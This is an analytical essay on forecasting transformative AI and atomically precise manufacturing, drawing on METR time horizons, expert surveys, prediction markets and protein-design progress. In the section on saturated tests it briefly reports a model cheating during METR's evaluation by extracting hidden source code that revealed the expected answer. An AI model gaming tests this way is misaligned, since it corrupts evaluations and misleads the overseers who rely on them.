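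The time horizons of leading models have grown more than 200-fold in three years. Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the last comes from METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
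|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluated) | At least 16 hours |

The doubling time depends on where we start. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, but from o1 to Opus 4.6 it doubled every 3.4 months. METR's original study, covering models since 2019, found a doubling time of about seven months. Time Horizon 1.1, a revised version with more tasks (METR 2026), found 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Several later estimates are close to four months.

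These differences matter a great deal over a few years. A horizon that doubles every seven months becomes about 3.3 times as long in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days becomes about 17 times as long.

Suppose we want to know when AI will manage half of the tasks that take a person a working month. This is the threshold that Megan Kinniment, one of METR's researchers, discussed in an interview covered by Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025). Starting from 16 hours, the number of doublings needed is

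log₂(167 / 16) = 3.4

We multiply the number of doublings by the doubling time to get the wait from March 2026. For an 80% success rate, we start from four hours instead, which adds two doublings.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% | Month-long tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 16 months (mid-2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (spring 2027) | 22 months (early 2028) |
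| 7 months | 24 months (early 2028) | 38 months (spring 2029) |

In 2025, when the longest horizon was about an hour and the accepted doubling time was seven months, the same extrapolation gave a date of around 2030. Cotra also had to revise a forecast, after a much shorter time. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. By early March, after METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

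The fastest rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power that goes into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Once that share is large, it can't keep multiplying, so the computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total spending allows.

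Time horizons may also measure ability unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. It found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's time horizon was near the start of the 2-to-30-minute range and o1's was just past the end. Doubling times that include those models probably exaggerate how quickly the underlying ability grew, but this effect can't explain progress since o1.

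However, AI companies increasingly use AI to improve AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Errors in the horizons matter less than errors in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between individuals would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date for month-long tasks by four to eight months. Choosing a doubling time of seven months instead of 89 days shifts it by fourteen months. The reanalysis couldn't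 test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it had, the measured times for the long tasks are too short, and the true doubling time is shorter than estimated.

### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models succeed at nearly everything in it. METR needs tasks that a model fails, because the failures show the task length at which its success rate drops. Without them, the length at which the model succeeds half the time could be almost anywhere beyond the longest tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

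The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is 3.6 doublings, more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a working month. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has urged readers to take the warnings about noise in this estimate literally. METR now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this version of the metric stops working at the last row of the table of models.

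*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task OpenAI's model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks used. The resulting estimate was 7.2 hours, with an interval that started at 13 minutes and had no upper limit.

Strong models can also spoil a test by cheating. When METR (2026) began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model broke the rules. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

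The choice of setup causes a similar problem on other benchmarks. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, when it used supporting software designed by OpenAI, but 62.7% with neutral software (Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Someone plotting progress on the test could reasonably use either score, and the resulting trends would be very different.

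METR has responded by changing its tasks. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five demanding tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of judging conceptual arguments. A larger update followed on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks much longer than the original ones, and some abilities still follow an exponential path.

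The new open-ended tasks gave a different result. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a model's horizon may depend heavily on whether a computer can check the answer.

### Clean tasks and real work

Tasks that suit automatic scoring differ from most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences that METR acknowledges. METR's tasks involve no other people or AI agents to work with or against, and few of them limit resources or punish mistakes. Lee points out that in a workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the work is good. Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were a small and unrepresentative group.

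METR's times also come from people who are skilled but new to the problem. Naam notes that someone who already knows the codebase or field might finish up to ten times faster. If so, a month of an experienced employee's work corresponds to about ten months on METR's scale. This adds 3.3 doublings, which roughly doubles the wait at any of the three rates.

Data from inside AI companies now allows a comparison with real work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its agents complete its own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. We can fit METR's curve to these numbers by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

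| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

At the 50% level, the horizon is much shorter than METR's but doubles at a similar pace, about every five months. At the 80% level, it would take about a year and a half to double. These figures are rough, and the 80% ones lie far outside the range of the two groups. Naam, who had more detailed data and adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible tasks, also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, and he gets nine for Google. He concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about real work and that the gap is growing.

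That conclusion holds for reliable performance, but the 50% horizon could show rapid progress over the same months. The 50% and 80% horizons can diverge because length isn't the only thing that makes work hard for AI. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. If a model is unreliable at certain kinds of work regardless of length, it will fail many short tasks too, and its 80% horizon will stay low.

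The 50% bar matters less when the result is easy to check. A programmer can let an agent try a bug fix four times and keep the version that passes the tests, but a hospital can't do that with a treatment plan. On the simple formula, raising the bar from 50% to 99% cuts a 16-hour horizon to about ten minutes, which puts month-long tasks ten doublings away instead of 3.4. At four months per doubling, ten doublings would take more than three years.

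METR's extrapolation estimates when AI will be able to complete month-long software tasks. Even reliable success at those tasks would not by itself make AI transformative, so estimating when transformative AI will arrive requires a further argument about which ability would be enough.

### From time horizons to the AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has tried to supply that argument. The first milestone it considers is an "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

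The original version of its model combines Cotra's metric with METR's. The forecasters first judge how long a time horizon an automated coder would need. They then estimate how much effective computation (hardware multiplied by algorithmic gains, as in Cotra's report) would produce that horizon, based on how the two have been related in the past. Finally, they project when a company will have that much, allowing for AI that speeds up the research. The threshold depends on their choice of horizon, whereas Cotra based hers on the brain.

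That choice is difficult because nobody has seen an automated coder. If one needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, getting there from four hours takes nine doublings, or three years at four months each. If it needs a horizon of ten working years, the wait is thirteen months longer. Because the horizon grows exponentially, large disagreements about the threshold lead to fairly small disagreements about the date.

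The shape of the trend can matter more. The project's forecasters have allowed for doublings getting faster, for instance because a two-year task requires nearly the same skills as a one-year task. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, nine doublings take about two years instead of three. All further doublings, however many, would take less than sixteen more months in total. Endless doublings can't happen in reality, but the example shows how a modest change to the assumptions can produce an explosive forecast.

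In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In its next update, the project reported slightly earlier dates again, and said that its model had improved and that it was somewhat more confident in it.

The group's original scenario already looks too fast in one respect. According to Naam, it had coding ability taking off quickly, so that by late 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take people months. He calculates that this overestimates performance on real work at AI companies by a factor of more than a hundred. The group had warned that benchmark times and real working times might differ greatly. A hundredfold error is less than seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months per doubling.

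### What could be extrapolated for APM

Nobody seems to have published a comparable series for APM, such as a long-running chart of atoms placed per hour or errors per operation, although individual papers report results that someone could use to start one.

One candidate measure of progress is the number of atoms that researchers arrange with a scanning probe microscope. *Positioning single atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope* (Eigler and Schweizer, 1990) describes letters made of 35 xenon atoms. *A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory* (Kalff et al., 2016) describes a memory that stored 8,128 bits, each in the position of a missing chlorine atom. The count grew about 230-fold in roughly 27 years, doubling every 3.4 years on average.

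Another candidate is the size of structures made from folded DNA. The shapes in Paul Rothemund's *Folding DNA to create nanoscale shapes and patterns* (2006) weighed about 5 million daltons, where a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom. Wagenbauer, Sigl and Dietz reached 1.2 billion in *Gigadalton-scale shape-programmable DNA assemblies* (2017). That is about a 250-fold increase in eleven years, or a doubling every 17 months.

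Two points are a poor basis for a trend, but extending these lines shows what is missing:

| Threshold | Atoms placed by microscope | Folded DNA |
|---|---|---|
| A structure of a billion atoms | About 2074 | About 2021 |
| A kilogram | About 2265 | About 2098 |

The kilogram is the wrong threshold because, in Drexler's scheme, people would build only the first small factory by such slow methods, and it would then make more factories. The important event is the first machine that can make most of its own parts, which might be tiny. A billion atoms might be a better threshold, but the DNA line passed it in about 2021 and there is still no DNA factory. A structure's mass doesn't show how stiff it is or whether it can make anything. The number of atoms placed by microscope is also an incomplete measure, since it ignores speed and the surfaces were flat. Moving the gap left by a missing atom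 around a crystal of chlorine and copper is very different from building a diamond gear.

The most serious attempt to plan the whole route was the *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems* (2007), by the research organisation Battelle and the Foresight Nanotech Institute, which Drexler co-founded. Productive nanosystems are nanoscale machines that make atomically precise products under programmed control. The roadmap surveys methods of making precise structures, from self-assembly to scanning probes, and sets out the research that might lead from these methods to better machines.

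The 2007 roadmap's name recalls the roadmaps of the semiconductor industry, which gave suppliers yearly targets for the size of the features on a chip. Chip makers could set those targets because they agreed on what to measure and had decades of data. The 2007 roadmap had no such measure, so a reader today can check whether particular techniques have improved but can't say that the field is, for example, five years behind schedule.

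Without an agreed metric, two people can accept every published result and still disagree by a century about when APM will arrive. One may see advances in DNA folding as steady progress towards APM, while the other sees them as progress on a different problem. Neither has to revise their forecast, because neither has said what number they expected to see. Forecasters then have to rely on reference classes or on their own sense of how hard the remaining steps look. They would also struggle to tell whether the field had sped up, which is what led many forecasters to revise their AI forecasts in 2026.

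AI also lacked a common scale for comparing scores from successive benchmarks until 2025, when METR measured how long tasks took people and used those times to compare models going back to 2019. Researchers could use old papers to build a similar record for atomically precise manufacturing (APM). A useful measure would probably combine the error rate per operation, the speed of assembly and the share of its own parts that a machine can make. That share is close to zero for every artificial system built so far, so the chart would be nearly flat at first.

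## What experts, forecasters and markets say, and how well they have done

Extending a trend gives a date only if somebody can judge what level of ability would be transformative, and APM has no agreed trend to extend. Many people therefore ask experts for forecasts. Thousands of AI researchers have given them since 2016, but for APM there are only a few individual guesses, one informal survey and some betting markets with hardly any traders.

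### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run its survey four times. For the latest round, it emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and Portfolio reports that 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%. The first three rows come from *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a forum post comparing the two questions. The last row comes from Portfolio, which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round.

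| Round | Machines can do all tasks | Machines can do all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The largest change came between the second and third rounds. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* closed on 3 August 2022, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For the next round, in October 2023, AI Impacts also expanded the pool from two venues to six, so some of the change may come from asking different people.

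The latest survey results appeared in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered. By then, METR's longest measured time horizon was more than twenty times as long. The sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. That could matter because company researchers seem to expect faster change. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories.

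A new survey with more company staff would therefore probably give earlier dates, though not necessarily more accurate ones. Company researchers see unreleased models, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on rapid progress. The same concern applies less strongly to AI researchers in general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field.

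Nobody knows what the 90% who didn't reply would have said. In the 2023 round, most of the groups the organisers compared responded at similar rates. This is mildly reassuring, but it can't show whether people with strong opinions about the future of AI were more likely to answer.

### Why the two questions give such different dates

The gap can arise without any respondent contradicting themselves, because AI Impacts asks some participants about tasks and others about occupations. It assigns the questions at random, so the two groups should have similar views, and the wording must account for nearly all of the difference.

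If respondents took both definitions literally, the date for occupations would be no later than the date for tasks, since occupations are made up of tasks. The AI Impacts wiki's definition of full automation requires only that such machines "could be built", so slow adoption shouldn't affect the date. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 round, Zvi asked whether researchers really expected the world to have AI that was better at everything and then barely use it for generations. AI would also be doing the AI research for about two of those generations.

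The most likely explanation is that most respondents had no date in mind before the survey and made one up on the spot, and that "every occupation" brought to mind different obstacles from "every task". Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. Someone who saw only the answers about occupations would have concluded that researchers had become much more pessimistic about progress, even though the answers about tasks had barely changed.

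Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, by 18 and 66 years. Researchers now expect faster progress under either wording, but the dates they give still depend on which wording is used. Quoting only 2042 as the year in which researchers expect human-level AI therefore leaves out half of the evidence.

The gap is smaller for the early years that planners often care about. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2027, and the same chance of their doing all occupations by 2037. That ten-year gap is still large, but both answers imply a serious chance of very capable AI within fifteen years.

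### Other panels, polls and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong track records. In the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, if it arrives this century. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) gave 2047.

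Forecasts are much earlier on Metaculus, a site where anyone can forecast and people are scored once the answer is known. In late July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters put the "first general AI system" at October 2032. Such a system has to pass a long conversation test against human judges and a set of written tests, and control a robot that can assemble a model car. About 1,800 forecasters gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which has to pass an easier set of tests and doesn't need a robot.

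The different definitions explain some of the 18-year difference between Metaculus and the expert panel. A system could pass every test on a fixed list and still be worse than a good professional in many occupations, so it wouldn't meet the institute's definition. The forecasters also differ. People choose which Metaculus questions to answer, so those who forecast AI may be unusually well informed about it, unusually excited about it, or both.

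The October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers gives the earliest dates. Besides the 22.3% who think AGI already exists, Playtech reports that 24.3% expect it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, for a total of 66%. Yet 52.4% also said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Because these shares add up to 118%, at least 18% of the researchers must hold both views. They presumably expect the breakthrough very soon, or answered the two questions without comparing them.

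Medians also don't show how much experts disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the example of a 2025 survey in which the institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at about 81% or higher, and another quarter at about 30% or lower. Such a survey can't show which group is right. Cremer and Whittlestone add that it doesn't show why the experts disagree or what would change their minds, and that respondents usually have no training in quantitative forecasting.

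In one survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described several scenarios for 2030 and asked panellists what share of the panel would later choose each one as the closest match. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as if it were the probability of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after the blogger titotal and others objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The average share can differ from the probability. If every panellist were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, even though nobody thought there was any chance of most panellists choosing it. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks when most of the panel will agree.

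### The few forecasts of nanotechnology

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford (*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*). The median respondent gave molecular nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI each a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median estimate of the chance of killing at least a million people was 25% for nanotechnology weapons and 10% for AI.

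These forecasts of harm also imply a minimum probability that the technology will arrive. Nanotechnology weapons can't kill a million people before somebody builds them, so a typical respondent must have given the technology at least a 25% chance of arriving by 2100. The respondents were attending a conference about catastrophes, so they were not a typical group of scientists, and few of them were experts on molecular machines.

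In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson guessed that something roughly equivalent to advanced nanotechnology was 100 to 300 years away. In 2015 Open Philanthropy asked its five interviewees about timing. Drexler and Phoenix thought that atomically precise manufacturing (APM) capable of changing society significantly might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to develop it. Moriarty, Jones and Marblestone expected it to take longer.

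Snodin's 2022 estimates are the most detailed, though he called them "very made up". If advanced nanotechnology is feasible, his median arrival date is 2110. Allowing for his doubts about feasibility, that implies a 10% to 35% chance of arrival by then. His estimate of a 4% to 5% chance by 2040 also allows for those doubts, and more than half of that chance depends on transformative AI coming first.

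Snodin thought the field had come perhaps 10% of the way to APM in the previous 35 years. At that speed, the remaining 90% would take 315 years. To finish by 2110, researchers would have to work about three and a half times as fast on average. Snodin had reasons to expect some acceleration, because hardly anybody had made a targeted effort and AI was already helping to model proteins. However, the lack of commercial demand for the first steps makes acceleration less likely.

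### What the prices on Manifold are worth

Manifold is a prediction site where people bet play money. The price of a "yes" share is supposed to reflect the probability of the event. Two of its markets on atomically precise manufacturing (APM) use Snodin's definitions: *Will complex atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* and *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* The site also has markets on core APM before 2040, and on core, complex and consequential APM before 2030.

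| Version | Before 2030 | Before 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Core APM | 14% (16 traders, November 2025) | 59% (3 traders, March 2025) |
| Complex APM | 15% (8 traders, July 2025) | 41% (13 traders, May 2026) |
| Consequential APM | 13% (15 traders, May 2026) | 45% (19 traders, April 2025) |

Prices should fall or stay level down each column, because the three definitions are nested. The consequential market is much harder to satisfy because it adds a price limit and requires about 33 times as much output from each kilogram of machinery. Yet its 2040 price was higher than the complex version's, and the complex version's 2030 price was higher than the core version's.

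The prices that break the rule come from different days, so traders may have changed their minds in between. But even equal prices would be strange, because they would mean that if anybody builds a complex system by 2040, somebody is virtually certain to build a cheap and fast one by then too. Snodin thought there was only a 10% to 50% chance that this would even be possible. A market on a self-replicating nanoscale assembler before 2040 stood at 53% in February 2026, with 36 traders. That isn't strictly comparable, since a machine could copy itself without meeting the definition of complex APM, but it is another very high price for a technology that nobody is close to building.

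Traders have little reason to correct such prices. In May 2026, a trader certain that complex APM would not arrive before 2040 could buy a "no" share for 59 units of play money and receive 100 in January 2040, a return of about 3.9% a year. A "no" share in the consequential market for 2030 cost 87 on the same day and offered about the same annual return. Traders who want a better return will leave both prices alone, even if they all think APM is impossible. The prices may therefore reflect the length of the wait more than traders' opinions of APM.

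Manifold claims that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That average covers many markets, and most of those already settled were about the near future, so it is very weak evidence that a market with 13 traders that closes in 2040 is accurate. Snodin's estimate of 4% to 5% for a broader technology is only one person's guess, but he explained his reasoning.

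### How past forecasts of AI turned out

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Critics of AI forecasts still quote him because no such machines existed by 1985.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of the year in which it was made. A date that close is exciting, but it is unlikely to embarrass the forecaster soon. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

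They also concluded that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had already failed. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported an error in the charts behind this comparison, so it is best not to rely on the comparison. The finding that the predictions differed by many decades is more reliable, and it means that most of them must be badly wrong, no matter when human-level AI arrives.

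More recent errors have mostly been underestimates of progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters predicted AI's progress on several tests of mathematics and language. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that score in July 2025. The institute found that both groups had underestimated progress on the other AI tests too. In 2026 it wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

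Forecasters' errors on several benchmarks are weaker evidence than they appear. Much the same advances in language models drove progress on all of them, so the errors may reflect a single surprise. A forecaster who expected the Olympiad result too late could still be right about AGI, since OpenAI's records of its own research tasks suggest that models can do extremely well on tests yet often fail at ordinary work.

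Similarly, the AI Impacts date for all tasks has moved earlier in every round. Forecasters who make good use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next revise their forecast, because they would already have included the expected change. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that researchers have been slow to update. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, there would still be a one in eight chance of all three being earlier, and the change between 2016 and 2022 was tiny.

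It seems reasonable to move the surveys' forecast dates somewhat earlier, because of this record and because the answers are old. There is no good basis in the record for choosing how many years to move them, since none of the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence has arrived yet.

### How past forecasts of nanotechnology turned out

In October 1995 *Wired* asked five researchers when the first molecular assembler would exist. They answered 2000, 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2025, an average of 2011. Drexler gave 2015. Richard Smalley gave 2000, but he may have been thinking of a much simpler machine, because six years later he argued that Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible. All five dates have passed, and nobody has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described.

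The estimate that Drexler and Phoenix gave Open Philanthropy is harder to score because it was about what a serious programme could achieve, and nobody has run one. APM did not arrive between 2015 and 2025, but the estimate assumed substantial investment and agreement on a route, and neither happened. The absence of APM is therefore only weak evidence against the estimate, and waiting longer won't tell us much more unless those conditions are met.

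Sceptics' predictions are no easier to check. Hanson's range doesn't begin until 2113, and the claim that APM is impossible can't be confirmed by any date, though a working machine could refute it.

### Whether the errors ran in opposite directions

Simon, forecasting AI, and Drexler, forecasting nanotechnology in 1995, were both enthusiasts working in young fields, and both expected their technology too soon. The AI forecasts that now look too slow come from much broader groups, asked after 2015. Nobody has asked thousands of chemists and physicists about APM, and they might have given very late dates that might have looked fairly accurate so far. These forecasts therefore don't show that people generally expect AI too late and nanotechnology too early.

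Forecasts of digital and physical technologies seem to go wrong in different ways, even when the same people make them. In the first AI Impacts survey in 2016, the median forecast was that AI would take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics contest for university students. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, well above the best human score. The forecasts in the same survey were about six years for a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker, and about eight for one to assemble any Lego set from its instructions. Both dates passed without a robot that could do the task.

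Similarly, the forecasters in the 2022 tournament who underestimated how well AI would do on tests also overestimated progress in climate technology, including how cheap hydrogen made with renewable electricity would be by 2024.

One possible reason is that software developers can try a new idea in hours and copy whatever works at almost no cost, while people who build physical things must wait for equipment, materials and repeated experiments. If so, we should expect forecasts of APM to be too early more often than forecasts of AI, because someone has to make and test every part. This lesson is plausible, but it rests on a handful of forecasts, and all except the Putnam one covered ten years or less. Forecasts of APM usually cover much longer periods.

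Famous cases can mislead because people remember the forecasts that were badly wrong. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Their median estimate for machines with adult human intelligence was about fifty years, or 2022, which was much more cautious than Simon's forecast and far less memorable. In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy found that AI hype probably peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how widespread it was.

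Stories about excessive caution have the same problem. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and within about a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. People use this story to argue that experts can be wrong about a technology such as APM. It shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens, because people rarely collect stories about the many ideas that eminent scientists dismissed and that never worked.

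Even systematic collections of forecasts miss some opinions. Armstrong and Sotala could study only people who had published a date, and someone with a striking date has more reason to publish than someone who doesn't know. In nanotechnology, people who think APM is impossible often give no date, so an average of the published years leaves out the most sceptical opinions. A better record would include everyone who was asked, allow "never" and "I don't know" as answers, and be scored at dates chosen in advance.

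## How either technology could bring the other forward

AI that could do the work of scientists could also work on advanced nanotechnology, so anyone who changes their forecast for AI should change their forecast for nanotechnology too, although people usually forecast the two separately. Nanotechnology could also bring AI forward, because nanoscale manufacturing might produce much cheaper computers for AI to run on.

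### Snodin's calculation

In 2022 Snodin estimated the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 by adding two cases. In one of them, transformative AI arrives first:

P(transformative AI by 2040) × P(nanotechnology is feasible) × P(someone develops it in the time left) = 16% × 50% × 40% ≈ 3%

In the other, nanotechnology arrives without transformative AI before it. He gave this 1% to 2%, which brings the total to 4% or 5%.

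Many forecasters would now put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 well above 16%. If the other two factors stay the same, a 50% chance of AI gives 10% for the first case, and an 80% chance gives 16%. The second case becomes less likely as the chance of AI rises, because it requires that AI hasn't come first. With a 16% chance of AI, that condition has about an 84% chance of being met, so Snodin's 1% to 2% for the second case implies a 1.2% to 2.4% chance when the condition is met. The table applies this range to the other AI forecasts in the same way.

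| Transformative AI by 2040 | Nanotechnology after AI | Nanotechnology without AI first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (Snodin) | 3% | 1% to 2% | 4% to 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.6% to 1.2% | About 11% |
| 80% | 16% | 0.2% to 0.5% | About 16% |

The third column is rough, since nanotechnology could also arrive shortly before AI. Weaker AI might also speed up nanotechnology, which would raise the rate. Even so, someone who gives AI an 80% chance is hardly forecasting nanotechnology separately, because nearly all of their 16% depends on AI.

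Snodin's 40% should change too, because AI that arrives earlier has longer to work on the problem before 2040. He didn't say when he pictured AI arriving. Suppose 40% is right for AI that arrives in 2032, and the chance of success is the same each year after that. Then the chance of failing for eight years is 60%, and for *n* years it is 0.6^(*n*/8).

| AI arrives | Years left | Nanotechnology by 2040, if feasible |
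|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 12 | 54% |
| 2030 | 10 | 47% |
| 2032 | 8 | 40% |
| 2036 | 4 | 23% |
| 2038 | 2 | 12% |

Someone who gives AI an 80% chance and expects it around 2030 should therefore put the first case at about 19%, not 16%. Someone who gives AI a 50% chance but expects it around 2036 should put the first case below 6%. The table's figures are probably too high for late AI, because a new manufacturing technology takes many steps and is unlikely to appear in the first year or two after AI arrives. Four of the eighteen years that Snodin considered have also passed.

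The 40% is the hardest number to defend. Anyone who expects superintelligent AI to do decades of research in weeks would put it near 100%, while anyone who expects years of laboratory work between generations of machines might say 10%. With AI at 50%, raising this factor from 10% to 90% raises the first case from 2.5% to 22.5%. Recent work on proteins offers some evidence, because AI well short of transformative already helps with the early steps of the soft path.

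### What AI has done for protein design

Drexler proposed proteins as a starting point for building molecular machinery, but they turned out to be very hard to design. In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, Drexler (2024) wrote that deep learning had removed this obstacle after forty years of disappointing progress.

A specialist used to need weeks or months in the laboratory to work out the shape a protein folds into, and could still fail. With DeepMind's program AlphaFold, anyone with a computer can get a predicted structure in seconds or minutes, according to *Advances in Machine Learning for Directed Evolution* (2026).

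Protein designers have the opposite problem: they start with a shape and need a chain of amino acids that will fold into it. The review *De novo protein design* describes the usual procedure. RFdiffusion generates a backbone, ProteinMPNN chooses amino acids that should fold into it, and AlphaFold2 predicts the resulting shape so that designers can discard the failures. Before these tools, computers mostly supplied rough candidates, which laboratories then had to improve by large-scale screening and directed evolution (repeatedly mutating a protein and keeping the best versions).

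The gains are clearest for binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target. *Deep Learning for Protein Complex Prediction and Design* (2026) reports that a program called BindCraft achieved laboratory success rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target. In *SeedProteo* (2025), the Chinese company ByteDance claims 70% to 80% for its own model, though it tested only two targets.

Software agents can now run the design procedure themselves. *SciForge* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent-driven system produced three backbones and fifteen sequences, then checked the two most promising with a structure predictor, all in about five minutes. The demonstration ended with those predictions, so it doesn't show that the proteins would fold correctly in a test tube.

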